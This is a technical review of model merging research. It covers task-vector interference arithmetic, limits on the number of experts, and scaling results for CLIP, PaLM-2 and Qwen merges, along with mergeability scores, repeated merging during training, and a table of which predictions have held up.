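Most experiments on why merging works use fairly small models and at most a dozen task vectors. People who merge language models often want to combine larger models and more skills, and the three accounts imply different answers about whether this will work.

### What each account predicts

Under the neuron-matching account, Entezari and colleagues expected the barrier between independently trained networks to vanish after their neurons are reordered only if the networks are wide enough. But two models fine-tuned from one base already have their neurons in matching order, so we can infer that this account does not predict that a larger base would help them combine.

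The researchers who developed the shared-history account made no prediction about size. However, the bound that Song and Zheng use to explain why a shared base helps also suggests what longer fine-tuning should do:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2)\big) - \tfrac12\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big] \le \frac{C}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2,$$

where $C$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between two models quadruples the rise in loss that the bound allows. Longer fine-tuning usually moves models farther apart, so it should make averaging riskier. The number of models shouldn't matter if they all learned the same task and share a convex basin, because the basin then contains their average. For different tasks, the account makes no prediction.

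Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use weight disentanglement to explain why larger models should combine better, although they proposed the explanation after seeing the results. A larger model can fit the training examples with a smaller change to each weight, so it stays closer to the region where the network is nearly linear and task vectors interfere less. The same reasoning favours short fine-tuning. They make no prediction about the number of tasks, but if each vector interferes slightly with the others, the interference should build up.

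### Adding up small amounts of interference

Suppose each task vector changes the output by 1 on its own task's inputs, which is the change that task needs, and by 0.1, up or down, on every other task's inputs. With $T$ tasks, each input receives unwanted shifts from $T-1$ vectors. If the shifts have independent random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical total is $0.1\sqrt{T-1}$. If they all have the same sign, the total is $0.1(T-1)$.

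For 8 tasks, this gives about 0.26 for independent shifts and 0.7 for shifts that agree. For 100 tasks, it gives about 1.0 and 9.9. Even slight agreement matters when there are many tasks. If the shifts have a correlation of 0.1, the typical total for 100 tasks rises from about 1.0 to about 3.3.

The usual remedy is to multiply all the vectors by a coefficient $\lambda$ below 1. If $\sigma$ is the typical total interference at full strength, and it helps as often as it hurts, the expected squared error is

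$$(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2\sigma^2.$$

The first term is the error from weakening the skill, and the second is the error from interference. The best coefficient is $\lambda = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$, and it preserves that same share of the specialist's improvement.

| Number of tasks | Shifts | Total at full strength | Best coefficient | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Independent | 0.26 | 0.93 | 93% |
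| 8 | Agreeing | 0.7 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 100 | Independent | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100 | Agreeing | 9.9 | 0.01 | 1% |

A smaller coefficient reduces the interference, but it weakens the skill in the same proportion. In the last row, the best coefficient leaves the base model almost unchanged.

This arithmetic assumes that the output is linear in the weights. In a real network, task vectors can also interact, which adds terms to the output that grow, to a first approximation, with $\lambda^2$. Lowering the coefficient therefore reduces these terms faster than it reduces the skills. Accuracy also doesn't track the output directly, because a classifier's prediction changes only when the interference exceeds the winning class's lead. Accuracy may therefore hold steady as the first few tasks are added and then drop.

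### Is there a maximum number of models?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, use similar statistics to argue for an upper limit on the number of experts, as researchers often call fine-tuned specialists. Their experts are LoRA adapters, which are compact weight changes that take far less memory to train and store than a full fine-tuned model. They treat each expert's weight changes as random numbers with mean zero, variance $\sigma_w^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between experts. The average of $n$ experts then has variance

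$$\sigma_w^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right),$$

which falls toward $\sigma_w^2\rho$. If every expert must lower the variance by at least $\Delta$, there can be at most $\sigma_w^2(1-\rho)/\Delta$ of them. More correlated experts therefore have a tighter limit.

This limit is loose. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, $\rho = 0$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, it allows 100 experts, but by the same formula the tenth is the last to lower the variance by at least 0.01. More importantly, lower variance in the merged weights doesn't imply a better model. If the changes are independent with mean zero, averaging more of them moves the merged model back toward the base and weakens every skill. The formula can therefore be used to estimate when the average stops changing much, but not how many skills the merged model can hold.

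In their experiments, scores levelled off as more adapters were merged. They merged 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 adapters with two methods that search for good combinations. With one of these methods, the score on a mathematics test rose from 11.8% with two adapters to 15.8% with four, and was 15.4% with ten. On a common-sense test, it rose from 64.5% to 71.1% with six adapters and then fell slightly to 69.9%. Most differences beyond four adapters are about as large as the variation between runs, so the results are better evidence of diminishing returns than that adding adapters makes merging fail.

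### Larger image models

In the CLIP experiments by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, the combined model's normalized accuracy rose with model size. Some of this increase comes from the base model, because larger base models do better on the eight tasks before any fine-tuning. The table therefore also gives a rough estimate, based on average accuracies, of how much of the specialists' improvement over the base remained when all eight task vectors were added.

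| Model | Base accuracy | Combined accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Improvement kept | Gain from linearized fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% | about 51% | 5.1 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 80.0% | about 52% | 5.8 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 85.1% | 88.8% | about 66% | 3.4 points |

Only ViT-L/14 keeps clearly more of the improvement. This makes sense because ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have about the same number of weights and differ mainly in how finely they divide the image. The evidence that size helps therefore comes from comparing two sizes.

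The last column shows how much linearized fine-tuning adds to combined accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say this gain shrinks progressively with model size, and they take that as a sign that larger models already behave more linearly. The gain falls from 5.1 points for the smallest model to 3.4 for the largest, but it rises in between. Larger models also have less room to improve. The gain closed about 23% of the gap between the combined model and the ordinary specialists for ViT-B/32 and about 32% for ViT-L/14, so the smaller gain is weak evidence of more linear behaviour.

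Their maps of disentanglement error are more direct evidence. For one pair of tasks (textures and scenes), the region of low error around the base weights grew with model size. The gap in single-task accuracy between ordinary models and their linear approximations was also narrower in larger models.

### Language models with up to 64 billion weights

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested much larger models. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 at four sizes, with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights, on eight kinds of language task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis. They did the same with an instruction-tuned version, which had already learned to follow written instructions for many other tasks. They then merged two, four, six or eight of the resulting experts at a time.

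They compared plain averaging, task arithmetic and two methods, TIES and DARE, that change the task vectors before combining them. TIES removes the smallest weight changes, chooses a sign for each weight and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE randomly deletes some changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

With few exceptions, larger models kept more of their experts' performance. The choice of base model also mattered a lot. When task arithmetic was used on models with 8 billion weights, going from two experts to eight lowered normalized performance from 0.66 to 0.39 with ordinary PaLM-2, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 with the instruction-tuned version. At 64 billion weights, the four merging methods performed about equally well on the instruction-tuned models.

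Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning further disentangles the weights, but they did not measure disentanglement. A stronger base model can also raise normalized performance without changing interference, so to separate the two explanations one would need to know how much of each expert's improvement remained after merging.

Merging also helped with kinds of task that none of the experts had trained on. With ordinary PaLM-2 at 64 billion weights, the merged model did about 30% better than the base on these tasks. With instruction-tuned models of at least 24 billion weights, merging more than six experts beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of task together. Strict weight disentanglement rules out such gains on untrained tasks, as it does the task analogies of Ilharco and colleagues. Large models seem to combine well partly because their task vectors have useful effects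 on other tasks.

### A scaling law for merging

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted one to 10,866 merged models. They used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and trained nine experts at each size: five in areas of mathematics, three in sciences and one in code. For $k$ experts and a base with $N$ weights, the average loss is

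$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = L_* + B N^{-\beta} + \frac{A_0 N^{-\gamma}}{k+b}.$$

The first two terms add up to a floor on the loss, which falls as the model gets larger. The last term is the part of the loss that shrinks as more experts are merged, with $b$ as a small correction. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The formula accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the average losses, and fits to merges of one, two and four experts predicted the rest of the curve well.

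Five experts gave about 85% of the improvement from one expert to nine, and six gave about 90%. These figures depend on the pool having only nine experts. If we set $b$ to zero and extend the same curve to a pool of 100, it takes ten experts to reach 90% of the improvement.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yadav and colleagues, where adding experts lowered performance on the experts' own tasks, because the two groups tested their merged models differently. Yadav and colleagues scored each merged model only on the tasks of the experts in it, so a merge of eight had to do more tasks than a merge of two. Wang, Gu and colleagues scored every merged model on the same domains and averaged over many choices of experts, so a merge of two lacked experts for most of those domains.

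Their proof explains the shape of the curve. The coefficients have a fixed sum, so a merge of $k$ experts uses each at a strength proportional to $1/k$. The mean of the merged weights over all choices of $k$ experts is the same for every $k$, but their variance shrinks like $1/k$. Where the loss curves upward, a smaller variance means a lower average loss. The floor is therefore the loss of an average over the whole range of experts, not the loss of a specialist. The law predicts when adding experts stops helping, but not how much of each skill the merged model keeps.

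Model size mainly affected the floor. With nine experts, the average loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion. Larger language models usually have lower losses even without merging, so this doesn't show that they merge better. The last term is more relevant, and it stayed flat or fell slightly as models grew.

The same kind of curve also fitted merges of Llama and Gemma models, including a pool of 16 experts with about 3 billion weights each. Scores on practical benchmarks levelled off sooner than the loss did, after about three experts when merging used task arithmetic. Wang, Gu and colleagues do not claim that those scores follow the law.

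### Do some updates survive merging better than others?

The number of vectors that a model can hold may depend on which vectors they are. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, give each weight update a mergeability score:

$$S(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{score on } \tau\text{'s task after merging } \tau \text{ with randomly chosen other updates}\Big].$$

To estimate the score, they merge the update with several random sets of other updates, test each merged model on the original update's task, and average the results.

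In one experiment, each update was an adapter that taught a Llama or Qwen model with 3 billion weights a single fact. The researchers took questions that the base model had answered wrongly, trained an adapter for each on a relevant Wikipedia page, and kept the adapters that corrected the answer. This left 639 adapters for Llama. The researchers then merged each adapter with up to 50 others. The adapters' scores varied much more than they would by chance if all adapters survived merging equally well.

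The best predictor of whether a fact survived merging was the gap between the probabilities the base model gave to its top choice and to the right answer. Facts with a small gap survived more often. The size of the coefficients may explain this, since each adapter in a merge of 51 has only a weak effect, which could be enough to correct the answer when the gap is small but not when it is large.

A second experiment used adapters for 81 language tasks on a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. Again, tasks on which the base model was more accurate had higher scores. This result is less informative because the score is the merged model's accuracy, which partly reflects how well the base model already did the task.

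The length of an update only weakly predicted how well it survived merging. In the single-fact experiment, the correlation between length and mergeability was 0.10. Among the 81 tasks, the least mergeable updates averaged 1.15 in length, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the other groups, which showed no trend. Rahamim and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found worse merging after longer training, which produces larger updates.

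They also tested whether mergeability belongs to the update or depends on the group it is merged with. They merged adapters that had a perfect score with partners from each level of mergeability. The perfect-scoring adapters did about equally well with every kind of partner, so the researchers conclude that mergeability is mainly a property of the update.

This test probably makes the partners seem less important than they are. An adapter with a perfect score had already survived every random group it was tested in, so it was likely to survive the new ones. Adapters with middling scores would have been a better test. The facts were also mostly unrelated, whereas Yoshida and colleagues found that similar image tasks interfere more than dissimilar ones. The merging method also matters, since plain averaging gave more adapters a perfect score than TIES did. Mergeability is therefore better understood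 as a property of an update together with a base model, a merging method and a typical set of partners.

### Merging during training

Researchers usually merge experts only after fully training them. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* that this lets the experts drift too far apart, and propose merging them several times during training.

1. Start a copy of the base model for each task.
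2. Train each copy on its own task for a fraction of the usual number of steps.
3. Merge the copies into one model.
4. Start the next round of training on every task from this merged model, and repeat.

They compared five rounds of merging with a single merge at the end, using the same total amount of training. The four skills were following instructions, mathematics, multilingual understanding and safety. With task arithmetic on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the five rounds raised average normalized performance from 0.706 to 0.857. Across four models and four merging methods, repeated merging did better in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was TIES on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, where performance fell from 1.108 to 1.087.

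Some skills got worse even though the average rose. On the Llama model, mathematics rose from 0.385 to 0.744 and multilingual understanding from 0.715 to 1.048, but instruction following fell from 0.583 to 0.375 and safety from 1.122 to 0.878. The average counts multilingual understanding three times, once for each of its benchmarks. If we weight the four skills equally, the average rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

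Im and colleagues then add protection for the weaker skills. After each round, they give more weight to tasks on which the last merged model did much worse than the newly trained copy. They also keep only weight changes that enough tasks support. With this method, the same Llama model reached 1.015, and its weakest skill scored 0.872.

The benefit of repeated merging is consistent with two of the explanations. Each copy trains alone for only a fifth of the time before it returns to a common starting point, so the copies share more of their history. Every round after the first also starts from a model that contains the other tasks' changes, so training can correct some of the interference. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

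Repeated merging requires all participants to synchronize their training, so it is unsuitable for combining models that different groups have already published. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of the number of tasks, because the sets contained different tasks. With repeated task arithmetic, normalized performance was 0.997 for 7 tasks, 0.970 for 8 and 1.021 for 11.

### Which predictions have held up?

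| Prediction | Origin | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from a larger base combine better | Implied by the explanation of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | Confirmed up to 64 billion weights, though stronger base models account for an unknown part |
| Longer fine-tuning makes merging harder | Ilharco and colleagues; also follows from the distance bound | Mostly confirmed, but the length of an update predicts little by itself |
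| More tasks mean more loss on each | Inferred from disentanglement | Confirmed for ordinary PaLM-2 with up to eight experts; the loss was small after instruction tuning |
| In very large networks, the perfect solutions often form a convex set | Song and Zheng | Contradicted at ordinary widths, where independently trained networks have high barriers |
| Wider independent networks connect after matching | Entezari and colleagues | Confirmed for some image classifiers; no steady improvement with size in Pythia language models |
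| Larger models combine better because they interfere less | Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | Untested beyond ViT-L/14 |
| Interference grows with the square root of the number of tasks, or in proportion to it | Inferred from the linear arithmetic | Untested |

The largest models in these merging experiments have 72 billion weights. Their losses fit the scaling law, but nobody measured whether their task vectors interfere less than those of smaller models. Computing the disentanglement error for the same pairs of tasks at every model size would test this without further training. To find out how interference grows with the number of task vectors, one could add them one at a time with a fixed coefficient and track the model's output on the first task. The 51-adapter merges come closest to this experiment in number, but each adapter had to preserve only one fact.
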